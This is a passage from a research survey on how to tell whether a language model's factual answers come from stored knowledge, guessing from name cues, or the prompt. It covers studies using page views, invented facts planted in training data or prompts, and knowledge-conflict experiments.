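Probability may also explain part of the difference between the sets. The main results use the highest-probability answers in each set. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability answers, states at the end of the prompt had larger effects. The recall set also contains well-known names while the heuristic set contains made-up ones, so the middle-layer peak might come from recognizing a name rather than retrieving the particular fact. A fairer comparison would use well-known subjects in both sets and include facts about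 them that the model has not stored.

### A mixed test set

CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, records a true and a false answer for each prompt. GPT-2 XL gives the true answer for 1,209 prompts, and according to Saynova and colleagues, the original conclusions from tracing rest on these. Their audit found that 510 of them probably involve heuristics. The template filter alone flagged 335, the name filter alone 155, and both flagged 20. About 478 others triggered no filter and have well-known subjects, so they may be exact recall. Of the remaining 221, 193 triggered no filter but have subjects with few page views.

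Some prompts give the answer away. For example, the word after "professionally plays the sport of ice" is almost certainly "hockey". Eight prompts contain a "not" that makes the supposedly correct answer false. One of them says that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of "medicine".

Tracing provides a partial check on the filters. Adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely for 22 of the 1,209 prompts, and the template filter had flagged 18 of those 22.

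Both main counts are uncertain. Of the 510 flagged prompts, 338 have well-known subjects, so the model may have stored those facts even though a cue was also available. The 478 may include guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact, which rules out the paraphrase test.

### Are page views a good stand-in for training exposure?

PRISM relies heavily on page views because its filters miss many cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about made-up subjects that triggered no filter, compared with 8,352 that triggered exactly one. All 1,771 must depend on undetected cues. Some of these cues are easy to guess afterwards. For example, the model assigned "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Similar cues could produce correct answers about real people.

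A page-view threshold cannot rule out guessing from names, because it only selects subjects that were probably in the model's training data. Two of the examples of exact recall are that Thomas Ong is a citizen of Singapore, where Ong is a common surname, and that the musical style Shibuya-kei comes from Japan, where Shibuya is a district of Tokyo. The model may well have stored both facts, but the test does not show that it used them.

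Page views are also an indirect measure of exposure. Saynova and colleagues used them because earlier research had found that they correlate strongly with memorization, but did not compare them with counts from their own models' training text. Views measure how many people look up a subject, while whether a model stores a fact probably depends on how often documents state it. A singer's page may have many readers even if few documents mention where the singer was born. Views from 2019 are a particular problem for GPT-2 XL, which dates from the same year, because some of them must have come after its training text was collected.

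Direct counts would be better, but even they would not prove recall, because a model can perfectly reproduce a passage it has seen without needing to remember it. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) studied passages from the Pythia models' public training data for which the model, given the first 32 tokens, outputs the next 32 exactly. A significant proportion of these passages were largely predictable from their openings, for instance because the text repeats itself. The researchers class a passage as guessed if the opening constrains about half of the continuation.

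### Sorting wrong answers

A model may also answer wrongly because it lacks the fact, has stored a falsehood, or has stored the right answer but failed to use it. Researchers try to separate these causes by asking about the fact again in a simpler, closed-book question.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collect six answers from the model to each question, one by always choosing the most likely token and five with some randomness. They treat six right answers as evidence that the model knows the fact, and six wrong answers as evidence that it does not. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right all six times for 66.0 percent of questions and wrong all six times for 30.6 percent, so few questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

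They then took the questions that a model had always answered correctly and changed the surrounding prompt. In some versions they told the model to be truthful, and in another they described a weak student who only needed a pass mark. Across three models, 3.7 to 6.4 percent of the answers became wrong on TriviaQA, and 7.1 to 13.9 percent on a second question set. For example, after an instruction to be accurate, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

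To check this division, Simhi and colleagues added a vector that shifted the model's activations from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. This supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help where the model has already stored the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on questions the model had shown it could answer, but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on the others. The gap is good evidence that the two groups differ, but some questions may still be in the wrong group, because a model that relies on a name cue could also be right six times in a row.

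The HACK design also puts missing facts and stored falsehoods together, because both can produce six wrong answers. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, try to separate them. They took 500 TriviaQA questions that a model had answered incorrectly with retrieved text in the prompt, removed the text, and compared the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. If *m* is the right answer's log-probability minus the wrong one's, the model's preference for the right answer is

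*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A value of 0.5 means no preference, and 0.25 means the odds favour the wrong answer by three to one. Where *p* was above 0.75, Tong and colleagues also checked whether the error persisted in six new answers to the original prompt.

| Label | Closed-book preference *p* | Wrong answers in six repeats | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored wrong knowledge | Below 0.25 | Not used | 238 |
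| Missing knowledge | 0.25 to 0.75 | Not used | 187 |
| Right knowledge, distracted by the context | Above 0.75 | 5 or 6 | 56 |
| Right knowledge, unstable answer | Above 0.75 | 2 to 4 | 12 |
| Unclassified | Above 0.75, or no usable result | 0 or 1 | 7 |

By this count, the model had the right answer available in at least 68 of the 500 cases, or about 14 percent. The proportions depend strongly on the questions. On Scientist QA, which asks a model to choose between two similar scientists, the model made 1,334 errors. Under the same thresholds, 72 came from wrong knowledge and 573 from missing knowledge. In 667, or half, the model appeared to have the right knowledge.

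The label "wrong knowledge" is stronger than the evidence for it. A model may prefer one wrong answer to the right one because it has stored a falsehood, or because a name or template cue suggests that answer. Tong and colleagues accept that their labels describe patterns of behaviour, not causes. The labels also depend on the thresholds. Of 453 Scientist QA errors in a subset where an earlier test had found the relevant knowledge, the new rules classify 66 as missing knowledge. PRISM's tests would help distinguish stored falsehoods from cued answers if researchers applied them to wrong answers. A falsehood that a model repeats in many wordings, with no cue to suggest it, is more likely to be stored, and finding it in the training text would strengthen the case.

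*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Scientist QA and uses it to test four more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at two reasoning settings. Each of the 2,925 questions names two scientists and gives a description that fits both, then adds a fact that rules one out. In the paper's example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Two closed-book follow-ups test whether the model knows how the decisive fact applies to each candidate.

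Depending on the model and setting, the model answered both follow-ups correctly in 36 to 80 percent of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5 percent. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model settings produced no errors, so the models could compare the candidates when given the facts. Most of the difficulty was in using the facts from memory.

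A model can still answer a follow-up question correctly by luck, especially if the question is yes-or-no. Tong and colleagues ask yes-or-no questions about the same scientists. To correct for a model's tendency to say yes to both questions, they compare its probability of "yes" for each.

They also tested one explanation for unused knowledge, that a phrase in the question can activate a stronger association with the wrong person. If so, removing the phrase should help the model answer correctly. They trained a detector to identify wrong answers from how models responded when such phrases were removed. With a Llama model, its AUROC was 0.910 on Scientist QA questions where the model knew the relevant facts, but 0.794 on the full set. That difference fits the explanation, since removing a misleading phrase cannot reveal a fact the model never stored.

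Fame alone does not explain these errors. Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the page views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose wrongly in 8.2 percent of cases where the wrong scientist was more famous, and in 13.5 percent of the other cases. All the models made fewer errors when one of the candidates was among the most famous 1 percent. Page views may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much a model knows about someone, but they don't reliably predict whether it will use a particular fact.

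### Why benchmark scores cannot make this division

Two prominent benchmarks from 2025 test closed-book recall without follow-up questions of this kind. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions about facts such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, with each response graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. FACTS Parametric, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has 2,104 questions. Human annotators confirmed that Wikipedia supports each answer, and the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. This benchmark adds the grade "unknown", which means that the automatic grader was unsure, not that the model was.

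Lucky guesses are rare on such questions because the answers are mostly specific names, dates and numbers. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model has stored many correct facts and can retrieve them. Errors are harder to interpret because the grader marks an answer "incorrect" whether it is a stored falsehood, an invention or a case where another wording of the question would have brought out the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, attempted 98.9 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions, answering 55.3 percent of the full set correctly and 43.6 percent incorrectly.

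When a model declines to answer a question, the score does not show whether it lacked the fact or could have answered. Claude Opus 4, for example, did not attempt 64.5 percent of the SimpleQA Verified questions. A fact supported by Wikipedia was probably in a model's training data, but the model may not have stored it. Both benchmarks are useful for comparing how many correct facts models store and retrieve, but they would need repeated questions and follow-ups to show why a model failed.

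### When recall looks like prediction

A model can also score well on a test meant to measure reasoning by recalling facts. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) built such a test from 286 pairs of a drug's target gene and a disease. Claude Opus 5 had to predict whether a drug programme advanced after completing Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. Given the names and a dossier of mostly genetic evidence, its accuracy was 0.783. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, accuracy fell to 0.531, close to the 0.521 it would get by always giving the more common answer. With the names but no dossier, accuracy was 0.836.

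The names clearly mattered, but the model might have used them either to reason from general biological knowledge or to recall what actually happened. To distinguish between these, Brilli and Georgila dropped the prediction task and asked the model for the historical record, allowing it to answer "unknown". It gave a substantive answer for 238 pairs, with an accuracy of 83.6%. Its predictions without the dossier were 84.9% accurate on the same pairs, a difference well within chance. The two sets of answers agreed on 93.7% of the pairs.

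The two answers also tend to be wrong on the same pairs. The reported figures imply that both were right for 193 pairs, both were wrong for 30, and only one was right for 15. If the mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be wrong for only about six pairs. The two tasks therefore seem to use much the same information.

That information could still be general biological knowledge. A model that had not stored the record might work out a plausible outcome and present it as a memory, so its "recall" would match its prediction. To test for more specific memory, Brilli and Georgila asked the model how many drug programmes the record listed for each pair, a number that biology does not determine. The model's 218 numerical answers tended to rise with the real counts (a rank correlation of 0.654), and this also held among pairs of similar prominence. The model answered that it recognised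 73.4 percent of the benchmark pairs, but only 6.3 percent of pairs absent from the records.

These results make it likely that the model had access to recorded outcomes, and recalling them would be enough to produce its score. The score is therefore not good evidence that the model can predict clinical success. But the results don't show that it used recall for any particular prediction. In a test planned in advance, the researchers found no significant association between recognising a pair and the prediction made without the dossier (*p* = 0.37). Outcomes from after the model's training would give a cleaner test, because the model could not have stored them, but this dataset comes from a single 2023 snapshot that does not date the outcomes.

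## Using invented facts to control what the model has seen

PRISM has to use page views to estimate how often a model has seen a fact, and the drug records have no dates to show which outcomes came after training. Invented facts avoid both problems. The model has never seen an invented fact before the experiment, and the experimenter then controls how often the model sees it, when, and in what wording.

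Researchers add invented facts to the training text to study how a model comes to store a fact, or put them in the prompt to study how well a model works when it has nothing stored about the subject. When the facts are added to the training text, a closed-book test before training measures how often the model gets the answer by guessing or from a cue in the name. Any later improvement must come from the training, though not necessarily from the fact itself.

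### Planting facts in the training text

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. (This is a different Chang from the one behind the INJ benchmark.) Their dataset, Fictional Knowledge, contains what this report calls invented facts. They then resumed pretraining OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and replaced a small part of the normal training text with their passages.

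They tested three depths of learning, with five test sentences per passage for each depth and 1,800 in total.

| Depth | Test sentence in the Mars example |
|---|---|
| Exact sequence | A sentence copied from the passage, about political reform under a leader called Zorgon |
| Paraphrase | The same sentence reworded, with the same ending |
| Combination of facts | A new sentence about the government speeding up Mars's move to democracy, which draws on several sentences of the passage |

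After each training step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a short phrase in every test sentence. Some models were trained on each passage ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Others were trained on ten different wordings of each passage, or on a single copy. Ordinary pretraining then continued until step 2,000.

The log-probability jumped soon after each exposure and then sank again. The jump was largest for exact sequences and smallest for combinations of facts, but when the wording varied, paraphrases gained almost as much as exact sequences. Identical copies produced larger jumps than varied wording but also faster forgetting, so both groups had reached a similar level by step 2,000. The model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. A checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from each exposure than one trained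 on 170 billion.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues computed the share of the gain that remained *t* steps after its peak:

*R*(*t*) = [ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the phrase, and "before" means before the first exposure. *R* fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of the time since the peak removed about the same share of the original gain. At the middle checkpoint, forgetting was slower after varied wordings than after identical copies, with slopes of 0.21 versus 0.25 for exact sequences and 0.15 versus 0.20 for combinations of facts. At the latest checkpoint, this advantage was smaller for exact sequences and reversed for combinations.

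If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next exposure, the gains never add up. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models fail to learn rare facts however long pretraining lasts. It would also explain how a model can lack a fact that its training text contains. But their evidence comes from changes in log-probability, and a phrase can become much more probable without becoming the model's answer.

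Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, controlled what their models saw from the start of pretraining by training them in matched pairs. The standard model learned from ordinary web text, and the perturbed model learned from the same text with about 80 million tokens inserted. The eight core models cover two sizes, 1 and 8 billion weights, and two amounts of training text, 100 and 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up at most 0.08 percent of the training text.

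The inserted material includes real text, such as passages from old books, and made-up biographies, such as that of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona, in 1968. For most collections, a random draw determined whether each text appeared in training 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In ordinary training data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simpler or concern someone more famous, so it is hard to know why the model memorized it. The random draw removes the link between repetition and these other traits, so the design can show the effect of repetition even for real text.

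It also provides two baselines: texts that were inserted zero times into the same model's training data, and the same texts in the standard model. These baselines are needed for the biographies because the researchers chose names to suit each person's nationality, so a model could guess one from the other. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate.

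With the same number of copies, models retained less when the total training text was larger. The final model had not retained insertions that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

After 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy if the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

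What a model saw during training is hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is a good reason to control it in advance. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish biographies they had inserted into the training data from ones they had not, using the probability that the largest perturbed model assigned to each text. The AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.538 for biographies inserted once, 0.652 for four copies, 0.897 for 16 and 1.0 for 64. The best of the four methods they tried reached only 0.571 for a single copy.

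It is less clear why some texts need so many copies. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines passages that Pythia models can reproduce word for word. The researchers divided these into passages that had occurred more than five times in training and passages that had occurred five times or fewer, then compared each group with passages that had occurred about as often but that the models could not reproduce. They estimated that learning from other text tended to undo the memory of the frequent passages and had little net effect on the rare ones. Repetition may therefore be needed to counteract this forgetting. But they selected the 32 passages in each group partly by whether the model had memorized them, so other differences between the passages could explain the pattern. A random draw like Hubble's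 would be a stronger test.

### Verbatim and factual memorization

A model may be able to recite a passage without having learned what it describes. Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training text word for word, while factual memorization means being able to use its content in another form, for example to answer a question. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset built to study the two separately.

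The researchers had GPT-4o sketch 100 made-up events and expand each sketch into a structured fact sheet. It then used each sheet to write documents in five styles (news article, social media feed, encyclopedia entry, corporate document and blog post), along with questions and answers. The researchers steered it away from science fiction because they considered the earlier Fictional Knowledge passages too futuristic to resemble ordinary web text. GPT-4o also tried to answer every question without seeing the source document, and the researchers kept only the questions it got wrong for their multiple-choice tests.

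Researchers finetuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent invented documents and 95 percent web text. In earlier trials with 50 or 100 percent invented documents, the models memorized the wording. To test for memorization, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. The rate of exact matches was near zero before training and stayed there for documents the model never trained on, so these texts were not predictable enough to complete by guessing. For documents in the training set, the rate rose as the documents were repeated more often.

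Models trained on the fact sheets fitted them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Models trained on the more varied documents improved more, although a person would probably find the facts more easily in the sheets. Apparently, the conditions that lead a model to memorize wording quickly differ from those that help it use the facts. But there were far fewer sheets than documents, so training repeated each sheet many more times in the same number of steps. Kirchenbauer and colleagues did not control for this repetition, so variety of wording may explain only part of the difference.

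Hubble's results fit the same distinction. When Wei and colleagues replaced identical copies of each biography with paraphrases, the larger model became better at supplying details from the name alone, at least with many copies. They also inserted test items from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark, in one of two formats. When tested on those items in the other format, the models did worse than on items they had never seen. Varying the wording does not always prevent such failures, since models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, still failed the original questions.

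### The held-out control

A model can get better at answering questions about planted facts without learning those facts, because it may have learned the general style of the documents or what right answers tend to look like. Researchers can check this by training the model on only part of the material and testing it on both that part and the rest. General learning should improve its answers on both parts, while learning the particular facts should improve them only on the part used in training.

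Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents describing two thirds of their invented events. Its accuracy on four-option questions rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent for those events, and from 30.5 to 43.4 percent for the remaining third, which the documents did not cover. The two gains differ by half a point, well within chance for about 3,000 questions. Training on web text alone produced no such rise, so the invented documents caused it. But most of the gain cannot have come from learning the facts being tested.

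Some of the questions suggest how this could happen. One held-out question is about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, and the options are "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and a phrase about acoustic engineering. Only "Thomas Bright" is a person's name. The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright" afterwards, though it had read nothing about the event. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of all the questions, and part of the improvement came from the model learning to reject it. The researchers also looked for names and words that the trained and held-out documents shared, but found no overlap that would explain which held-out questions improved.

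The same control gave the opposite result in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026). The paper studies reinforcement learning, a form of finetuning in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The models write out their reasoning before answering, but the reward depends only on the final answer. In the paper's illustration, a model considers the claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects it, and answers correctly. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false claim.

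They took false claims from rewarded answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim as the target and three other plausible options. Their memorization score for a claim *h* is:

*m*(*h*) = average recall of *h* at later checkpoints − recall of *h* at the last checkpoint before the model trained on it

Recall is 1 if the model picks the claim and 0 if not. The subtraction matters because the model generated these claims itself, so unlike invented facts, they may already have been in its weights.

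The control used false claims extracted in the same way from the models' answers to questions that were not used in training, so these claims were never rewarded. Across six open models and two question sets, the average score was 4.83 points for the rewarded claims and 0.17 for the control claims.

| Test | Gain on trained material (points) | Gain on held-out material (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
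| FictionalQA, accuracy on questions about events | 13.4 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
| Atmakuru and Goyal, false claims about stories and articles (QuALITY) | 5.66 | 0.47 | 5.19 |
| Atmakuru and Goyal, false claims on trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 4.01 | −0.13 | 4.14 |

The near-zero held-out scores rule out several explanations for the rise. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more confident in general, which could have made it favour its own false claims whether or not it had trained on them. The model could also have become better at multiple-choice tests, or learned to spot the target from the way GPT-4.1-mini wrote the options. Any of these would have raised the held-out scores too. But the two sets of claims come from different questions, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of rewarding one false sentence from the effect of training on that question.

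Retracting a claim during the reasoning made almost no difference. On the trivia questions, the scores for retracted and unretracted claims differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. After training on the false claim, the models were 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was an option.

Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that picks a claim from a list might not produce it unprompted, so they also measured the log-probability of the claims given the original questions. It rose sharply for rewarded claims but did not rise comparably for held-out ones. An increase of about five points per claim is modest, but between 25 and 55 percent of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, so the models had many claims to memorize.

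### Putting invented entities in the prompt

Replacing the real people and places in a document with invented ones stops a model from answering questions about it from memory. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that a poor score on invented material is hard to interpret by itself. The model may lack the background knowledge it usually relies on, or the questions may be too hard for it. To tell which, researchers need a version of the same task that uses real people and places.

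Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, compared models on real and altered material, but used different questions for each. They had a language model replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to reword it. They produced 900 multi-step questions about the altered passages and compared them with 900 questions about real facts, taken from three existing benchmarks. Models did considerably worse on the altered material, and Wu and colleagues concluded that memorized data had inflated scores on the older benchmarks.

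Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, object that the new questions may just have been harder. The two sets contain different passages and questions, so a difference in difficulty could account for the entire gap. Because the new questions have no real version, researchers also can't check whether a model's wrong answer would have been right in one.

MemoReason has 100 documents, which are introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. Each has 12 questions, for a total of 1,200 tasks. Each document also has ten invented variants with the same sentences and reasoning steps but different names, numbers and dates.

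Replacing names and numbers carelessly would make a document incoherent. If a text describes fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. The researchers wrote rules for such totals, for the order of events and for plausible ranges, such as how long a person can live. A program then chose numbers that satisfied the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to check that nothing by those names existed. Claude also drafted the annotations and questions, and human reviewers corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs.

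Each document has three kinds of questions. Some have answers that change with the replacements, such as the number of years between two events. Others have answers that stay the same, which could include a yes-or-no question about which event came first, because the rules preserve the order. The rest have no answer in the document, and the model should decline to answer them. The table shows how nine models' accuracy on reasoning questions changed when they received the invented version.

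| Correct answer | Change in accuracy (points) | Statistically clear changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with the replacements | −8.1 to −6.5 | Drops in all nine models |
| Stays the same | −6.0 to +1.5 | Drops in three models |
| Not in the document | −5.5 to +4.2 | A few, in both directions |

The largest drop in accuracy for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points, for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that require an inference other than arithmetic or reasoning about time. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent, which means it made 1.8 times as many errors. Accuracy also fell in all nine models on questions that only require finding a stated fact, though for three of them the drop could be due to chance.

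When the models answered incorrectly, they rarely gave the real-world answer. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, Tighidet and colleagues found that between 1.0 and 3.2 percent of wrong answers matched the original, depending on the model. To check whether the new names had hidden the cue for recall, they restored the real names in a further test of four models and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0 and 3.2 percent.

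Models therefore rarely copy a remembered answer, but this measure would miss cases where they only partly rely on memory. For example, if a model subtracted a remembered date from one in the document, the result would probably match neither the real answer nor the new one.

Gu and colleagues use a similar design on a larger scale. They built two collections of more than 6,000 documents that describe the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They subtract a model's score on the invented collection from its score on the real one and call the result the knowledge advantage gap.

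Because the two collections match, the researchers can also ask the questions closed-book, without giving the models the documents. Models should then score close to zero on the invented collection, so the gap reflects what they have stored about the real one. When the models could retrieve the documents, they improved on both collections, but a gap remained. The two matched designs are good evidence that models do better with familiar material even when the text they are given is enough to answer the question.

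### Does familiarity explain the gap?

Replacing a name changes more than whether the model has seen it. If stored knowledge explains the drop, the drop might be largest for documents about the most frequently mentioned subjects. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with Olmo-3-7B-Think by counting how often the replaced names occur in its training data. They found no clear relationship (correlation −0.103, 95 percent confidence interval −0.252 to 0.028). All the documents concern famous subjects, which may have made a relationship hard to detect, but other explanations for the drop remain possible.

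Invented names can differ from real ones in how they are tokenized. A common name such as "Paris" is often a single token, while "Velanthor", one of MemoReason's invented places, probably takes several, so the model has to track a longer and stranger sequence through the document. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) addresses a similar problem in puzzles about number words. It builds made-up words from short tokens drawn at random from the model's own vocabulary and puts spaces between the meaningful parts so that the tokenizer does not merge them. *Behemoth* (2026) replaces nearly all words with numbers, and in most of its experiments every subject and object is exactly two tokens long. This makes names equally long and unconnected to anything real, but the text no longer closely resembles normal language.

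Odd names cannot explain the whole MemoReason gap. In a test on 400 questions whose answers stay the same, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed, even though the replacements looked ordinary. But that version attaches false dates to real names, so the contradiction may have caused the loss, rather than unfamiliar material. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the clear loss, 3.8 points, came from changing only the names.

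A more direct test would combine the two uses of invented facts by training a model on documents about Velanthor and then repeating the reasoning questions. If the gap closed, familiarity would be the likely cause, because the name's spelling and tokens would not have changed.

Invented names can also coincide with real ones. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often samples of real and made-up names appear in the Pile, the public text collection used to train the Pythia models. Depending on the type of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for made-up ones. A median of 2 means that at least half of the made-up names in that group appeared twice or more, so those names are not strictly new, although their appearances may have nothing to do with the invented facts. For models with undisclosed training data, researchers can only search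 the web, as they did for MemoReason.

Descriptions can also reveal a real entity. If a document calls an invented athlete the greatest sprinter in history, a model may associate the athlete with a particular real person, whatever name the document uses. The MemoReason annotators made such phrases vaguer where they could.

Making names stranger reduces the risk of a coincidence but makes them less plausible. *PhantomBench* (2026) tries to balance the two by joining parts of real words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". The new term looks scientific, but its familiar parts may suggest a meaning. GPT-2 XL's confident answers about the made-up people in PRISM show that a model can answer confidently from such cues, so researchers still need to measure how often a model guesses correctly.

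### Unseen and untrue at the same time

Before an experiment starts, an invented fact is both new to the model and untrue. If a model processes "Velanthor was liberated in 1938" differently from a real historical fact, either property could be the reason. This seriously limits the use of invented statements as controls for truth probes.

Adding an invented fact to the training data partly separates exposure from truth. After a model has been trained ten times on a claim about the fortieth government of Mars, the claim is still false, so a change in the model's responses reflects exposure and not truth. To test the opposite case, a true claim absent from the training data, researchers need real events from after training ended.

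Neither exposure to invented facts about the government of Mars nor the ability to recall them shows whether a model treats that government as real. That becomes the main question when researchers write documents to make a model believe a falsehood.

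## Testing whether an answer comes from the weights or the prompt

MemoReason and SynthWorlds use invented names so that a model has nothing stored to draw on. A conflict prompt contradicts something the model has probably stored about a real subject, so the model's answer is evidence of whether it used the prompt or its weights. Researchers also use conflict prompts to train probes that detect the source, but the answers alone are informative if the experiment has the right controls.

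### What "Warsaw" and "London" show

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick built conflict prompts that state a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", then ask "What is the capital of Poland?" and leave the answer blank. They paired every country with the capitals of all the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. In this example, they counted a reply containing "Warsaw" as memorized and one containing "London" as in-context.

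The answer "Warsaw" is fairly strong evidence of parametric memory, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt and a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. The evidence is weaker when the answer can be guessed from the country's name, as with Guatemala and Guatemala City.

The answer "London" is evidence that the prompt affected the answer, as long as the model doesn't say "London" whatever the prompt contains. Pairing each country with many cities makes this easy to check, since the answer should change when the city does. But "London" doesn't show whether the model has stored "Warsaw", because the model may have stored it and followed the prompt anyway, or may have had no other answer to give.

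Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized answer 43 percent of the time and the in-context answer 26 percent of the time. The other 31 percent of replies contained neither city. Some of these could be stored falsehoods, because Yu and colleagues count only the true capital as memorized. If a model had stored Sydney as the capital of Australia and still answered Sydney when the prompt named a different city, its answer would count as neither. Tighidet and colleagues avoid confusing where an answer comes from with whether it is true by first recording the model's own closed-book answer, right or wrong.

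Yu and colleagues also changed the source of the answer by intervening on one attention head in Pythia-1.4B that pushed towards the memorized capital. When they multiplied the head's contribution by −0.7, in-context answers rose to 86.2 percent and memorized answers fell to 4 percent. On CounterFact, the same change made both kinds of answer rarer. The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it seems to help with recalling places, not with choosing between sources in general.

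### Checking what the model had stored

Suppose a model can correctly answer 40 of 100 questions without supporting text in the prompt. When the prompt then gives a conflicting answer to each question, the model keeps its stored answer for 30 of those 40 and gives the prompt's answer to the other 70 questions. Its memory rate across all 100 questions is 30 percent. But it had no right answer to keep for 60 of them, so the better measure is the rate among the facts it knew, which is 30 out of 40, or 75 percent.

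| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts known closed-book, out of 100 | 40 | 90 |
| Known facts kept under conflict | 30 | 45 |
| Pooled memory rate | 30% | 45% |
| Memory rate among known facts | 75% | 50% |

The pooled rate makes Model B look more reliant on memory, although Model A holds on to far more of what it knows.

Many studies report a memorization ratio, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, defined as

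*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies with the original answer and *p*ₛ is the share with the substitute answer from the prompt. The ratio leaves out replies that match neither answer, but it has the same weakness as the pooled rate. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) warns that a ratio between 0 and 0.2 may mean only that the model never knew the original answer.

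*Memory vs. Context?*, by Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, repeats the capitals experiment on 31 models and adds five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. It also measures closed-book recall, in which the prompt contains no false statement. In that test, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights named the right author for 0 percent of the books. Their near-zero memory rates for authors under conflict therefore reflect an inability to recall the authors, most likely because the models never stored them, rather than a preference for the prompt. For capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion weights answered 85 percent or more of the closed-book questions correctly, so the weights and the prompt did compete on those facts.

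The same check applies to the finding that larger models rely more on memory. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between size and memory rate was 0.81 for authors and for founders, but only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages. The correlation is strongest for the types of fact that small models recall least, which suggests that part of it comes from larger models recalling more facts. Fouilhé and colleagues report closed-book recall beside the memory rates but do not recalculate those rates using only the facts each model can recall, so their figures can't separate this effect from a greater reliance on memory.

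The researchers also gave the models an easier closed-book test, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Every model scored at least 50 percent on every kind of fact, which the researchers take as a sign that even the small models' weights favour the right answer. But random guessing would also score about 50 percent on a two-way choice, so a score near that level is no evidence that the weights store the fact. Even a score well above it could come from a cue, for example if only one of the two candidate authors has a name in the same language as the book's title.

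### How wording, filler and frequency affect the choice

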